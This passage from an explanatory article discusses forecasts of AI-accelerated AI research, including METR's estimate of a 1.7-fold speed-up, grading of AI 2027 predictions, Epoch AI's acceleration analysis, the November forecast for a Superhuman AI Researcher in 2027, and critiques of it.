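METR's assessment came out less than three months later. The AI Futures Project calculated that it implied AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the August model's probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4%.

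Other forecasters had also expected a smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5-fold in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He thinks forecasters should have taken the companies' own statements more seriously.

### Keeping pace with AI 2027

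The *AI 2027* scenario provides another comparison, because it made many numerical predictions. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025, progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The individual results varied a lot:

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | about $20 billion at OpenAI |
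| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| AI's uplift to software research | behind pace |
| Growth in total compute | mostly on pace |
| Growth in the largest training run | probably behind pace |

Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the trajectory on the published graph, which contained an error.

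Preliminary results in July raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August the forecasters put it at 70–90%. Yet by their reading of METR's assessment, AI's contribution to research in November was five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be right because the overall figure also covers benchmarks, revenue, valuations and chips. But AI's contribution was one of the measures behind the scenario in February, so it must have risen very quickly since then, unless the earlier estimates were too low or METR's is too high.

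### An earlier acceleration

AI capabilities had sped up once before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date, on four measures of capability. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data and tested how well the curve predicted the following six months.

The ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines predicted them best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on a programming benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, which may explain the difference.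 However, it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

This acceleration began in 2024, when AI was doing much less of the research, so it's better evidence for a change in training methods than for a feedback loop. METR's figure may also include some of it. Mowshowitz gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, and its first months came before reasoning models. A slow start to that period would make the following year look faster, which fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025.

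Several accelerating curves also fitted Epoch AI's data well, and Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. A faster straight line and a curve that keeps bending upwards can look alike for a year or two but lead to very different takeoff dates.

### The November forecast

In their *Q3.5* update, Lifland and colleagues said METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for expecting a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had put only a 50% chance on SAR before 2029. The new forecast draws on several extrapolations:

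| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| AI takes over more of Anthropic's research tasks at the recent pace | late 2027 |
| Each ECI point adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if a software intelligence explosion happens | sometime in 2027 |
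| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7× speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The taste extrapolation gives two dates because only one allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The extrapolation assumes no further speedup from automation, so SAR could arrive in 2027 even if progress continued at its present speed.

The uplift-per-point method estimates how much each extra ECI point has added to AI's usefulness in research, then extrapolates the rise in that amount. It gives December 2027 if the staff's self-reports are accurate. If AI contributed almost nothing a year ago, its usefulness must have grown faster since then, and the date moves up to July.

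Extrapolating Anthropic's automation data also gives a date in late 2027. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company has begun to report how much of its research is done by AI and how it divides its compute. If outside evaluators verify those figures, as Anthropic plans, later extrapolations can rely less on employees' impressions.

To get the filtered runs, the forecasters took simulations from the existing AI Futures Model, with its existing parameter ranges, and discarded those that didn't match the 1.7-fold speed-up. In the median remaining run, AI's research taste already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026, which helps explain the very early SAR date. The dates are later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs that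 reached 1.7.

Filtering works well if the model is mostly right and only some of its settings are wrong. But when fewer than one run in 25 matches the data, the equations themselves may be wrong, and then the surviving runs can match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. The other methods aren't independent confirmation, because several start from METR's estimate or from reports by the same company's staff.

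### Why the model missed the speed-up

Lifland and colleagues considered changing both the model's parameters and its structure, but reached no strong conclusions. One of their top candidates for a change concerns coding by AI close to the AC level.

The model's equations suggest why that stage matters. If software provides half of progress, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up needs software to improve 2.4 times as fast. With the median settings used earlier, automated coding can achieve this only when AI does about 98% of coding tasks. At 90%, software improves at most 1.7 times as fast, which limits the overall speed-up to about 1.35 times.

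If METR is right, Anthropic may already be close to AC. Partly automated coding may also help more than the model assumes, or AI may be helping considerably with choosing and designing experiments. A company close to AC will soon run out of gains from coding and will need better research taste or more experiment compute, whereas one that already benefits from AI's taste is closer to SAR.

### How far the trend can be trusted

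Tadepalli (2026) makes the most detailed case against the November forecast in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, after at first largely endorsing METR's findings. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. In Greenblatt's model of research, twice the usual trend level of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

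Anthropic had good reason to add experiment compute, because faster researchers can use more of it. In the same model, tripling software progress through labour alone requires a labour uplift of about 7.4x, but if experiment compute rises in proportion to labour, tripling both is enough. Tadepalli calculates in a follow-up that allowing for this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

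Public accounts can't settle the question. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds fast growth in the total, but the total includes training and serving customers as well as experiments. If the company bought more experiment compute because AI was useful, one could fairly say that the resulting progress is still due to AI. But the source of the progress matters for forecasts, because an acceleration that needs ever more chips for experiments can last only as long as the company can get them.

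Tadepalli also finds the reported labour uplifts implausible. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, software progress would be about 2.9 times as fast (7^0.55). Giving up its AI would then hurt the company at least as much as giving up 91% of its experiment compute or firing 98% of its researchers. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour uplift of only 1.3-fold and an overall speed-up of 1.10- to 1.12-fold. But GPT-5.2 was already a capable coding assistant, so the uplift compared with having no AI must be larger, as Tadepalli also expects.

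METR has doubts about such surveys. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. These problems make it harder to tell whether AI labour could have produced the twofold figure, though they don't undermine the figure itself, which comes from measured capabilities. If the real uplift is close to 1.3, something else must explain most of the doubling.

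Much of the evidence also comes from well-specified tasks with clear answers, and Epoch AI's three accelerating measures mostly cover mathematics and programming. Progress may be slower in work that companies can't check automatically, such as choosing a research direction. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers METR's central finding significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how hard METR looked for slower parts of the work.

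The assessment covers only one company. The AI Futures Model forecasts the leading company's progress, so the lower estimate of 1.4-fold, which includes slower companies' models, could hide the acceleration it is meant to predict. Tadepalli raises a better objection by asking how Google DeepMind's new Gemini models caught up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's if those two companies had much stronger internal AI to help them. Part of the answer may be that Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models are still ahead.

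METR's figures also provide no evidence about the step from SAR to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). People who expect that step to take many years usually think AI will lack data from outside AI research, and faster AI research doesn't show they are wrong. The 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 therefore depends on how the AI Futures Project models the later stages.

The forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) falls between the two positions. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. Small errors in the rate of acceleration can shift these dates a lot, and there is only about a year of data on the current acceleration.

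### If SAR arrives before compute growth slows

In August, Lifland's median date for AC was January 2030, about when the AI Futures Project expects compute growth to have slowed. On that forecast, most of takeoff would happen in the slower years. If SAR instead arrives in 2027, the slowdown would come too late to delay AC or SAR and could affect only the progress after them.

How much remains by 2030 depends on the returns to research, *r*. In the earlier example, AI does all the research and the next milestone takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. If *r* is 1.2 and compute triples every year, reaching that milestone takes 1.6 years. Starting from an SAR at the end of 2027, AI would reach it in mid-2029, before the slowdown. If *r* is 0.5, it would take 3.8 years even if compute kept tripling, so the slowdown would come about halfway through and delay the milestone further.

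A shortage of data from outside AI research could similarly delay TED-AI until the 2030s, even if SAR arrived on time. The company would still have gained from the years of fast compute growth. If experiment compute triples in both 2028 and 2029, an SAR that arrives at the end of 2027 will have nine times as much by the end of 2029.

Slower input growth could also matter much sooner if Tadepalli is right about the cause of the acceleration. Keeping experiment compute at twice its trend level maintains the 1.24-fold boost, but another such boost would require compute to rise further above trend. In that case, a shortage of chips or money in 2027 would slow research before SAR arrived, even if AI labour kept improving.
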